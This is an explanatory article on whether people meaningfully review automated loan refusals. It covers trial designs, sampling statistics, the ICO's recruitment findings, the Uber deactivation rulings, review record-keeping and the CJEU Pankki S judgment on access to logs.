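Even in the randomised car-loan experiment, the researchers couldn't observe repayment for applicants who were refused, whether a person or the software made the decision. About 7% of applications became loans, but many of the other applicants were probably approved and took a different lender's offer.

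A lower default rate can therefore come with a worse result for applicants. Suppose underwriters approve 100 of 1,000 applicants and 24 default, while software approves 80 of a similar 1,000 and 18 default. The software's default rate is lower, at 22.5% against 24%, but 76 people received and repaid a loan from the underwriters and only 62 from the software. These numbers are invented, and the default rate alone can't show whether the actual software was stricter.

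In the Chinese study, the researchers can see whether a loan is repaid when an officer overrides the software's refusal, but not when an officer refuses a loan that the software recommended. *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a discussant's slides on the paper, suggests counting the loans that officers refused against the software's recommendation. If they make up less than 5%, the missing repayment data are a small concern, but at 20–30% the study's comparisons would need much stronger caveats.

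Even that count would leave out the people who matter most here, those whom both the software and the officer refused. An officer with automation bias would confirm the software's mistaken refusals. The high share of overrides at the Chinese lender can't show that its officers were free of this bias, because the study covered only approved loans.

Arizona State University quotes Lu as saying that human-AI teamwork reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. Measuring wrongful rejections requires either lending to people the evaluators refused or having a good estimate of how they would have repaid. The researchers had repayment data for the applications, so they could mark every answer the 150 loan specialists gave. But such data normally exists only for borrowers a lender has already accepted, and they may not resemble the people lenders refuse.

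Costello and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Puri, Rocholl and Steffen, in which loans that officers approved at their discretion performed no differently from other loans. If the score alone would have refused these borrowers, discretion helped applicants who were as reliable as the bank's other borrowers, even though a bank might see no benefit in it.

### A trial that could find them

A lender could measure wrongful refusals by randomly assigning borderline refusals to document review. If it normally refuses applicants whose repayments exceed 35% of their income, the trial could include everyone between 35% and 42%, which would cover the freelance translator at 40%.

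All participants would agree to take part and upload their documents before the lender assigned them to a group. Otherwise people without good documents would drop out of the review groups but stay in the others, and the reviewed applicants would look better than they are. The trial would have four groups:

| Group | What happens | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic review | The refusal stands, but applicants keep their right to ask for a review | How many ask, and how many of those succeed |
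| Review after seeing the result | A reviewer sees the refusal and its reason, then reads the documents | How ordinary document review performs |
| Review before seeing the result | A reviewer calculates income from the documents, then sees the refusal | Whether judging first reduces automation bias |
| Approval without review | The lender grants the loan | How borderline applicants repay in general |

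Without the fourth group, the lender would see how people repay after a reviewer approves them but would learn nothing about the people the reviewer refuses.

Suppose reviewers approve 25% of their files and 8% of those borrowers default, while 12% default in the group that gets loans without review. Because chance decided who went into each group, the lender can work out the default rate *x* among people whom the reviewers refused:

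*0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × x = 12%*

This gives a default rate of about 13.3% among the applicants the reviewers refused, so the reviewers would have separated safer applicants from riskier ones. If the lender breaks even at a 10% default rate, both their approvals and their refusals would have been right on average. If the borrowers they approved had also defaulted at 12%, reading the documents would have added nothing.

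In the example, nearly 87% of the people whom the reviewers refused would have repaid, so repayment by one person doesn't prove that refusing her was a mistake. The better test is whether a group that reviewers refuse is safe enough to lend to. If the self-employed applicants they refuse would default at only 6%, the reviewers are probably too strict with them. The lender could make the same comparison for women and men or for recent migrants, if it had enough cases and a lawful basis for using the data.

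A study would need about 880 loans on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between default rates of 8% and 12%. At a 25% approval rate, each review group would need about 3,500 files. At 40 minutes per file, reviewing both groups would take about 4,700 hours, roughly a year's work for two or three people. If loans averaged 5,000 euros and each default cost 3,000, the lender would lose about 317,000 euros on the 880 loans without review, before counting interest from borrowers who repaid.

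The trial would also have to run long enough for differences in defaults to show. In the car-loan experiment, the difference just below the 125% limit became statistically clear only after about two years. Reviewers may also change over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) deals with effects that change as people see more of an algorithm's output. A reviewer who reads carefully in the first month might confirm most refusals by the sixth, so the lender should compare early and late decisions.

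If a lender approves loans at random, some borrowers will end up with debts they can't repay. In the EU, the lender would have to limit random approval to applicants who fail its own stricter cap but still meet the consumer credit directive's test of likely repayment. It could also keep the loans small and waive charges for anyone who falls behind.

A lender that won't take this risk could still test for automation bias by choosing at random which of two credit models' scores each reviewer sees. The models should be equally good, because deliberately showing reviewers a worse score for some applicants would be unethical. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in American college admissions, used two models that performed about equally well overall but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. If approvals of otherwise similar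 applicants followed whichever score reviewers saw, the reviewers would be relying on the software more than on the documents. This test wouldn't show who would have repaid.

A trial of borderline cases would miss some of the people who most need a review. The system counted no income for the man with the severance payment, so he was nowhere near the cutoff. The lender could add a smaller sample of applicants who failed by a wide margin because of the income figure, and have reviewers read their documents without approving anyone at random. If reviewers often found that the income figure was wrong, the lender would know that distance from the cutoff is a poor guide to which refusals need human review.

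## How quality-assurance sign-off differs from individual review

A lender can use a trial like that one to learn how good its decisions are, but reviewers read the documents of only a few hundred or a few thousand applicants. Most of a lender's routine checks are similar, in that someone looks at a rule, a report or a sample of files to learn whether the process works as designed. In individual review, someone considers whether the lender should refuse a particular applicant.

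A process can refuse the freelance translator's loan application while working as designed. A quality checker would then find nothing to correct, even though a reviewer who saw her invoices would approve the loan.

| | Quality-assurance sign-off | Individual review |
|---|---|---|
| What the person examines | A model, a rule, a batch or a sample of decisions | One applicant's documents and circumstances |
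| When | Before launch, at intervals, or after refusals have taken effect | Before the refusal takes effect, or after the applicant asks |
| Who does it | Model validators, managers, auditors | An analyst who can interpret the documents |
| Power | To change or stop the process | To change this applicant's result |
| Who benefits | The lender and later applicants | The applicant |

The same person rarely has authority over both the model and individual loans. An auditor may be able to have a model withdrawn but not to grant a 5,000-euro loan, which is a decision for an analyst who usually can't change the model.

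### Steps with features of both

In batch approval, a manager receives a list of the day's refusals and releases them together. Like an individual reviewer, she can stop any refusal before the letter goes out. But if she releases 200 refusals in ten minutes, she spends an average of three seconds on each. If she reads two of the files properly, those two applicants get individual review and the other 198 get sign-off.

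The value of a second signature depends on what the second person reads. A colleague who works through the accounts independently gives the applicant another individual review. One who reads only the first analyst's note might spot a gap in the reasoning, but will repeat the analyst's mistake if the note leaves out the applicant's parental leave. If both the analyst and the colleague merely confirm the software's result, the applicant gets no individual review despite the two signatures.

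The EU's guidelines expect a reviewer to have the authority to change the decision. In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Mike (2026) concludes from European court and regulatory decisions that the reviewer also needs criteria for interpreting the software's output. A second signature given without such criteria approves the decision without properly reviewing it.

A reviewer who sees only the score can't assess the applicant individually, even with full authority and plenty of time. If the screen shows just a ratio of 40% and a cap of 35%, she can only agree with the refusal or guess. Approving the loan on a guess would help that applicant, but it wouldn't be individual review, because she wouldn't be basing the decision on anything in the applicant's file.

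Staff who check for data entry errors open each applicant's documents, so a lender could easily count their work as individual review. The checker compares the 24,000 euros on the form with the 24,000 in the accounts and ticks a box. This check is useful because it would catch a 42,000 typed as 24,000, and correcting that error could turn a refusal into an approval. But the checker's task doesn't include judging whether last year's profit is a fair measure of income. The same accounts may show that an equipment purchase lowered the profit, but she has no reason to mention it.

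A lender can't turn a series of automated steps into a human decision by assigning a clerk to one of them. Mike argues that successive automated steps can amount to an automated decision if their combined effect on someone's credit or livelihood is serious enough.

### Employers who thought people were deciding

Recent British findings on recruitment show how employers can require a human review that does not actually happen. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that talked to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them thought their software only supported decisions, according to *Meaningful human involvement*, a part of that report. They generally required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and select by hand who went forward. But the evidence indicated that in practice the employers were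 using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

The problem was worst for candidates with low scores. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at these candidates' scores or answers. In its case study, the software rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review all of them. The manager concentrates on the green candidates, may review some amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated even though a person clicked the button. A single hiring round may therefore combine human decisions about the successful candidates with automated decisions about the rest.

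Because the employers wrongly believed they weren't making automated decisions, they hadn't given candidates the required safeguards, according to the ICO's *Key findings*. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on.

These findings concern hiring, and the ICO neither audited the employers nor studied what happened to the candidates. An employer also has less reason than a lender to look at low-scoring applications. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs, so it must reject nearly everyone and can fill its posts without opening a low-scoring application. A lender judges each applicant against a standard and loses business when it refuses a good one. Even so, the banks in the Berlin study took a second look at red files only in exceptional cases.

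The recruitment findings are a good reason to be cautious about organisations' self-reports. In a government survey that the ICO cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These figures cover all sectors, and an organisation that checks one output in 20 could honestly say it checks them.

### Why spot checks aren't enough

Occasional spot checks don't exempt British lenders' refusals from the rules on automated decisions. The ICO says ad hoc spot-checking is insufficient because some decisions go unchecked. A lender that checks 300 of 6,000 refusals has still made the other 5,700 by software alone, and must offer those applicants the safeguards the rules require.

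Spot checks don't satisfy the right to human intervention either. The ICO explains that the applicant exercises this right after learning about the decision, whereas she doesn't request a spot check. Even if quality staff checked the translator's refusal last week, the lender can't use that check to answer her request.

Both statements come from draft guidance. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising published on 13 November, still lists the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The draft doesn't discourage sampling itself. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the draft also stresses that organisations need adequate ways to diagnose quality problems and assess whether their systems work properly.

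### What a sample of 300 files can find

Suppose a lender refuses 6,000 applications a month and 4% of the refusals are wrong, a lower share than in the earlier cost example. That makes 240 mistakes. Reviewers read a random 5% of the refusals, or 300 files, and can expect to find about 12 of them. The usual 95% margin of error is

*1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.022*

or about 2 percentage points. The lender can therefore say that roughly 2% to 6% of its refusals are wrong. It can repeat the exercise every month to see whether the software is getting worse.

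Even if the lender then approves the 12 applicants, about 228 other people remain wrongly refused, and the lender doesn't know who they are. A sample of 1,200 files would narrow the margin of error to about one percentage point, which is probably more precision than a manager needs, but it would still miss about 192 of the people wrongly refused.

The estimate is much weaker for small groups. If 900 of the refused applicants are self-employed, a random sample of 300 contains about 45 of them. If reviewers find that about 10% of those 45 refusals were wrong, the margin of error is nearly 9 points, so the true rate for the self-employed could be from about 1% to 19%. Drawing half the sample from self-employed applicants would cut the margin to less than 5 points, but the lender would then have to weight the two halves to get the right rate for all refusals.

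All these figures also depend on what the checkers count as a mistake. Suppose the software broke the lender's own rules in only two of the 12 cases, and in the other ten followed a rule that didn't suit the applicant. A checker who looks only for broken rules finds two errors in 300 files and reports 99.3% accuracy. That figure correctly measures how often the software followed the rules, but it counts ten refusals as correct even though those applicants should have had a loan.

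A sampling programme outside lending shows how misleading an official accuracy figure can be. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, by Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, uses data on nearly 600,000 cases from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides American veterans' appeals over benefits. Staff attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of judges' draft opinions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft.

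The Board claimed 94% accuracy, but the study found that figure inaccurate, according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019). David Ames, one of the researchers and a former head of the quality review office (SIEPR, *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*), called it "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems".

*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion study of three federal agencies, found deep tensions in the agencies' goals for quality assurance. Lenders face a similar tension. A random sample of refusals gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but a lender that wants to correct as many wrong refusals as possible should review the files most likely to be wrong, and the error rate in those files won't represent the rest.

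### Finding a faulty rule

Sampling is still the better tool when many mistakes have the same cause. Suppose an update made the lender's software leave parental benefit out of income. The omission affected 120 of the month's refusals. Forty of those applicants would have been refused anyway, and the other 80 are among the 240 mistakes. The sample of 300 files should contain about four of those 80. One such file could be an isolated slip, but four would point to a fault in the software.

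If the lender reviewed refusals only on request and 2% of refused applicants asked, it could expect to hear from one or two of the 80, and different reviewers might handle them. Analysts who read every file would correct all 80, but they might do so every month without anyone fixing the software.

Once the lender knows the cause, it can search its records for the other refusals that the omission caused. On average, the sample will have included six of the 120, so 114 remain to reopen. The table assumes that reviewers spend 20 minutes on each file and miss nothing.

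| What the lender does | Hours of reading | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the sample | 100 | 12 | 228 |
| Reads the sample and reopens the other 114 files | 138 | 88 | 152 |
| Reads every refusal | 2,000 | 240 | 0 |

Reopening the affected files takes 38 hours and corrects 76 more refusals. If a lender repairs the software without reopening the files, next month's applicants benefit, but those 76 people remain refused, as does everyone the omission affected in earlier months.

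Quality assurance can prevent repeated mistakes only if someone asks why they occurred. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the veterans' board checked a random sample of draft decisions every month but hadn't fully assessed the underlying causes of common errors.

The 152 mistakes that remain may have little in common. One applicant bought a van, another was ill for three months, and a third has just signed a contract that none of the forms had a place for. With a larger sample, the lender would find a few more of these people, but correcting one case wouldn't help it find the next, so they need individual review.

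### Classifying a lender's process

Since lenders use different names for these steps, it helps to take one refused applicant and ask what each person involved actually did:

- Did this person read the applicant's own documents?
- Did this person consider whether the lender should refuse her, and not only whether staff and software had followed the rules?
- Could this person have approved the loan?
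- Did this happen before the refusal took effect, or because she asked for a review?

She had an individual review only if all four answers are yes for the same person.

A hypothetical bank refuses 300 applications a day. A clerk compares every form with the applicant's payslips or accounts. A credit manager then goes through the refusals on a screen that shows the score, the repayment ratio and the reason for refusal. She can overturn any refusal and finishes the list in two hours, an average of 24 seconds per applicant. A month later, an auditor reads 5% of the files in full.

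At a hypothetical online lender, software refuses 6,000 applications a month without human involvement. Each refusal message includes the figure that decided the result and an upload button, which about 120 applicants use each month. A reviewer reads what they upload, recalculates their income and can approve the loan.

The bank has people involved in every refusal, but they provide three forms of sign-off, none of which passes the test for individual review. The clerk reads the accounts but can't approve anyone, the manager can approve but hasn't read the accounts, and the auditor gets involved only after the refusal, and not at the applicant's request. The online lender gives individual review to the 120 people who ask for it, but not to the other 5,880.

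The bank could change this by giving the manager enough colleagues to read the documents before they decide.

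## How a lender can show that a named person examined the file

If the bank in the last example gave its credit manager enough colleagues to read the documents, its refusal letters would look the same. Showing that a person read a particular file therefore requires other evidence. A written procedure that tells staff to read files isn't enough, as Uber found when some of its drivers sued it.

### Two reviewers and a protocol

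Uber closed the accounts of four drivers and accused them of fraud. The drivers argued that software alone had made the decision, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber replied that the software only looked for signs of fraud, using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team made the final decision. Its internal protocols required them to analyse other facts as well, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati.

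The Dutch law firm De Clercq reports that a team could close an account only if two employees agreed, and that the Amsterdam district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention in 2021.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided otherwise for three of the drivers. Uber hadn't explained how its employees had influenced these decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that it had contacted the three or let them give their side. WageIndicator's case summary, *Uber / Drivers*, adds that there were no examples or figures for drivers whom the risk team in Kraków had spoken to before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently. The judges found that the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act". Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers, also quotes this phrase.

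The remaining driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, and nobody disputed that the interview took place. An interview doesn't prove that the interviewer had an open mind, but Uber held it for that driver in particular, whereas the protocol was the same for all four.

Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions, likewise describes the outcome as a finding on the facts, so two employees and a protocol could still be enough for a company with better evidence. Hearing from the person affected also matters more in a fraud accusation than in an affordability check, where the documents may contain all the information needed. But a lender whose only evidence is a procedure and two signatures would be in much the same position as Uber.

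The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over deactivations that it found involved no human review. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, says the deactivations were temporary for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent for low customer ratings. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber will appeal. *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026) reports that Uber says people are now involved in such decisions. To prove that, Uber would need records of what those people do in each case.

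### A full record and an empty one

In its draft guidance, the ICO asks for a record of each review but doesn't list what the record should contain. It also recommends systems with an audit trail that shows the key decision points and the factors considered at each. This trail, like the logs the EU's AI Act will require, covers what the software did, so the lender has to add a record of what the reviewer did.

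The table shows two invented records for the freelance translator, whom the software refused based on her latest year's profit. Both reviewers had the same documents.

| Item | Full record | Empty record |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Jana Brandt, credit analyst, personal login. May approve consumer loans of up to 25,000 euros alone. Trained on self-employed accounts in January. | User "Credit 2" |
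| Documents opened | Accounts for both years, 10:02 to 10:11. Equipment invoice, 10:11 to 10:13. Proof of parental leave, 10:13 to 10:14. Six recent client invoices, 10:14 to 10:18. | None listed |
| Questions to the applicant | Phone call at 10:19. Will she have to replace the equipment soon? She expects it to last four years. | None |
| Reviewer's own income figure | 35,500 euros, entered at 10:25 | None |
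| System's figures, shown afterwards | 10:26. Income 24,000 euros, repayments 40% of income, cap 35%. | Not recorded |
| Circumstances and reasons | "Profit fell because she was on leave from April to August and bought equipment for 6,000. No similar purchase the year before. Invoices since January are back to the earlier level. I added the purchase back and averaged the two years. Repayments are 27% of that. If I spread the cost over four years, they are 28%." | "reviewed, decline confirmed" |
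| Outcome | Approved at 10:34, against the system's result | Refusal stands |
| Software | Score model 4.2, affordability rules of 1 February | Not recorded |

Most of the full record takes none of the reviewer's time, because the lender's software can store the login, the times and the version numbers. She has to write down only her figure for the applicant's income, the question she asked and her reasons.

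The lender should save each entry as the reviewer makes it and show any later change as an addition. Otherwise a manager could fill in the record after a complaint arrives. The record should also leave out facts that aren't needed for the decision, such as the nature of a freelancer's illness.

### What each entry proves

If the lender records the reviewer's name, an auditor can question her and check whether she had the training and the authority to approve the loan on the day of the review. The name doesn't prove that she did the work, since a colleague might have used her login. She may also have had little real freedom to approve the loan, for instance if her manager demands a written defence of every approval but never of a refusal.

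The list of documents shows what the reviewer could have known. In *Automated Decision Making*, an early ICO blog post on human reviews, Binns and Gallo say that reviewers should weigh factors besides the system's input data. If the list contains only the application form and the score, the reviewer had little information beyond what the software had already used.

Logged review times are better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. A lender whose log shows 11 seconds can hardly claim that the reviewer studied two years of accounts. Nine minutes is long enough, but the analyst might have opened the file and left the desk.

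Her own income figure is harder to fake. The number 35,500 doesn't appear in the documents or on the system's screen, so she must have worked it out or got it from someone who had. A second analyst can repeat the calculation from the same papers. However, a reviewer who has already seen the system's figure of 24,000 can simply copy it. The lender's software should therefore hide that figure and the score until she has entered her own figure, and keep her first entry even if she changes it later. She still won't be entirely independent, because she knows that applications reach her only after the software has refused them.

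The phone call is the only entry that someone outside the lender can easily confirm, because the translator will remember whether anyone rang. The question asked on the call also suggests that the reviewer had noticed something in the accounts that the documents didn't explain. But a caller can follow a script, and a missing call proves little because a good reviewer may have nothing to ask if the documents are complete.

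Written reasons help show that a reviewer examined the file only if they are specific to that applicant. "Income insufficient for the amount requested" would fit thousands of refusals, and a reviewer can pick it from a menu. An auditor can test the reasons by checking whether they would also make sense in another applicant's file. "Reviewed, decline confirmed" fails this test because it would fit both a translator who took leave and one who lost her main client, although only the second should have been refused.

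Text-generating software has weakened this test. A program can read the invoice and write a paragraph about this applicant, with the right amounts and dates, which the analyst can approve with a click. Lenders needn't ban such help, since some good analysts write badly. But they should keep the program's draft alongside the final text and record when it was produced. If the draft existed before the analyst opened the accounts and she changed nothing, the final text is poor evidence of her thinking. An auditor can also choose a few files from the previous week, give the analyst the documents without her notes, and ask her to explain each decision.

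Overriding the system's result shows that the reviewer had real power in that case. Agreement could follow a careful review or no review at all, so the reviewer's reasons matter most when they confirm a refusal. That is also when the applicant is most likely to challenge the decision. For the translator who lost her client, a good note would name the client and give the date of its last invoice.

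An auditor can use the model version to rerun the application on the same software and to find other applicants whom the same fault affected. The model version contains no information about the reviewer.

### Patterns across many files

A lender can write one good record for a file it expects a regulator to ask about, but it is much harder to make thousands of records look as if someone read the files. Auditors can therefore check, across many files, how long reviews take, how often reviewers override the software, whether they catch planted mistakes, and whether two reviewers agree on the same file. The figures below are invented.

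#### Time per file

A reviewer who closes 90 files in a working day of seven and a half hours spends at most five minutes on each, on average. An average of 12 minutes could mean that every file took 12 minutes, or that half took one minute and the other half took 23, so the lender should report the median and the share of files that reviewers closed in under two minutes.

The lender should also compare review times across types of applicant. Two years of accounts take longer to read than three payslips, so if reviewers spend the same time on self-employed applicants as on employees, they are probably not reading the accounts. But if the lender sets a minimum time, some reviewers will leave files open until it has passed.

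#### Override rates

Reviewers' overall override rates are misleading if they handle different applicants.

| | Employed applicants | Self-employed applicants | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 4 overrides in 400 files (1%) | 12 in 100 (12%) | 16 in 500 (3.2%) |
| Reviewer B | 1 override in 100 files (1%) | 48 in 400 (12%) | 49 in 500 (9.8%) |

Reviewers A and B override the software at the same rate for each type of applicant. B's overall rate is three times A's because B gets more self-employed people. Assigning files at random would remove this difference. If A's rate for the self-employed were also 1%, a manager should find out why, because the same kind of applicant would then have a much better chance of an override with B.

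A low override rate, like a low reversal rate, can come from accurate software or from reviewers who confirm everything. It may also mean that the lender has used past overrides to correct the software. For example, if reviewers used to reverse dozens of refusals a month because the software ignored parental benefit, those overrides would disappear once the lender corrected the rule.

A high override rate can come from careful reading, poor software, a bonus for approvals or a target. Suppose six of every 100 refusals are wrong and a reviewer reverses six at random to meet a target. Her override rate matches the error rate, but on average she corrects only 0.36 of the six mistakes, or about one for every 280 files, and approves more than five people whom the lender had good reason to refuse.

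#### Planted test files

To check whether a reviewer reads files carefully, the lender needs test files for which it already knows the right decision. It could take 20 old cases, change the identifying details and include in each a document that justifies reversing the refusal, such as an invoice for a single large purchase. It should mix in 20 similar files in which the refusal is correct, because a reviewer who approves everyone would get all of the first 20 right.

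If a reviewer finds 16 of the 20 mistakes, her score is 80%, but with so few files her true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. If ten reviewers together find 160 of 200, the estimate for the team is much firmer, roughly 74% to 86%. The lender shouldn't rank individual analysts on one round of tests.

Test files with planted mistakes come closer to proof than the other measures, because a reviewer can't find a hidden invoice without opening the papers. Reviewers should know that the lender uses test files but be unable to recognise them. A perfect score shows only that a reviewer catches the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant. The reviewer may still miss a circumstance that nobody at the lender has come across.

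#### Blind second reviews

In a blind second review, another analyst reads the same documents without seeing the score or the first analyst's conclusion. A high overall agreement rate can hide disagreement about which refusals to reverse. Suppose two analysts read the same 200 refused files and each would reverse 20 refusals. They agree on 170 files, or 85%, but only five of those are reversals, so each analyst would refuse 15 of the 20 applicants the other would approve.

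The agreement looks high because both analysts confirm most refusals. If each reversed 10% at random, they would still agree on 82% of files (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Here it is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, so an applicant's result at this lender would depend heavily on who reads the file.

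A high kappa would show that analysts apply the same standard, but not that the standard is good. Two analysts who both learned to ignore equipment purchases will make the same wrong decision about the translator.

### Who may see the reviewer's name

The lender needs to record the name of the person who examined the file, but the applicant usually has no right to see it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered this issue in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a case about a Finnish bank referred to as Pankki S. J.M., a customer who also worked for the bank, learned in 2014 that colleagues had opened his customer data several times in the last two months of 2013. In 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked it who had looked at his data, when and why.

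The bank explained the purpose but withheld the names. J.M. had advised a customer who was owed money by someone with J.M.'s surname, and the internal auditors wanted to know whether J.M. was the debtor. The Finnish data protection authority refused to order the bank to disclose more, reasoning that the logs were data about the employees and not about J.M.

The Court of Justice partly agreed with him. It held that customers have a right to learn the dates and purposes of such consultations, because they need this information to check whether the bank used their data lawfully. They can learn the names of employees who acted on the bank's instructions only if the names are essential for exercising their own rights, and even then the employees' rights also count. The Finnish court still had to decide the dispute itself, according to the CJEU press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-579/21*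 (2023).

J.M. doubted the bank's account of why his colleagues had looked at his data, but he didn't claim that they had acted without authority. For a doubt of that kind, the Court pointed him to the supervisory authority, which can demand any information it needs from the bank.

The log matters more to a refused borrower than the name of the employee who opened her file. The Court observed that logs show how often and how intensively staff consulted someone's data, so the person can check whether they did so for the stated purpose. The translator could learn that someone opened her accounts on 12 March to review her application, or that nobody did. The ruling doesn't settle whether she could also demand to know how many minutes staff spent on each document. A blank log doesn't prove that nobody reviewed her file, because staff may have read the papers in an email or on a printout.

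She can probably get the substance of the review as well. The Court repeated that personal data include opinions and assessments about a person, and information that results from processing her data. The reviewer's written reasons and figure for her income seem to fit this description. She would then be entitled to a faithful copy rather than a general summary, although the lender might be able to withhold parts to protect trade secrets or other people.

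An applicant might need the reviewer's name in unusual cases, for instance if she suspects that the reviewer was her former husband. If she only wants to know whether the person who refused her also reviewed the refusal, the lender can tell her by staff code that analyst 14 made the decision and analyst 22 reviewed it. This fits the Court's advice to choose, where possible, a way of giving information that doesn't infringe other people's rights.

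| Who asks | Can they see the name? | What they can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's auditor | Yes, if the lender gives its auditors access | Questioning the reviewer and comparing reviewers |
| Data protection authority | Yes, if it needs the name for its task | Checking the lender's account against the log |
| Court | Depends on national procedure and on the dispute | Hearing the reviewer as a witness |
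| Applicant in the EU | Usually no | Needed only where her rights depend on it |

The 2023 Luxembourg ruling doesn't prevent a reviewer from introducing herself on the phone, and a lender whose analysts sign their letters will have fewer of these disputes. But some analysts have good reason to withhold their names, since an angry applicant could find them at home. British courts don't have to follow the ruling, though they may take it into account.

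### What to ask after a refusal

An applicant should first find out whether the lender says a person made the decision, because her rights depend on the answer. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision covers only decisions made solely by software. It ordered that information for three Uber drivers but not for a fourth, who had had an interview. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings, criticises this reading because software can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision, and prefers the Austrian data protection authority's broader 2020 view. Under the court's reading, a lender that can prove human involvement may owe a business borrower less of an explanation, although the new consumer credit directive entitles private borrowers in the EU to an explanation either way.

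She could send the lender these questions:

1. Did software alone refuse my application, or did a person take part before the refusal took effect?
2. Which figure or fact decided the result, and which documents and period did it come from?
3. On what dates did your staff open my documents, and for what purpose?
4. What income did the reviewer calculate, and what reasons did the reviewer record? Please send me a copy.
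5. What is the reviewer's role, and could that person have approved the loan?
6. Will someone who didn't make the first decision review it with the documents I am sending now?

The Pankki S ruling is the basis for the third question and probably the fourth. She has no clear right to an answer to the fifth, but a lender that has given its reviewers real authority loses nothing by saying so. In the sixth, she asks for more than the rules guarantee, since they don't require a different reviewer.

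She shouldn't wait for the answers before sending her evidence and asking the lender to recalculate her income from it.

If the lender doesn't answer a borrower, or she doesn't believe the answer, she can complain to the data protection authority, which can check the lender's letter against the lender's logs and learn the reviewer's name. She can also go to court, but that is slow. After the Amsterdam ruling, Uber still didn't give two drivers the transparency the court had ordered, and by October 2023 it owed 584,000 euros in penalties at 4,000 euros a day, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* (2023). Those drivers had the support of a union and a campaign group. For a borrower on her own, the most useful evidence is a letter that says an analyst assessed her accounts, together with a log that shows nobody opened them.
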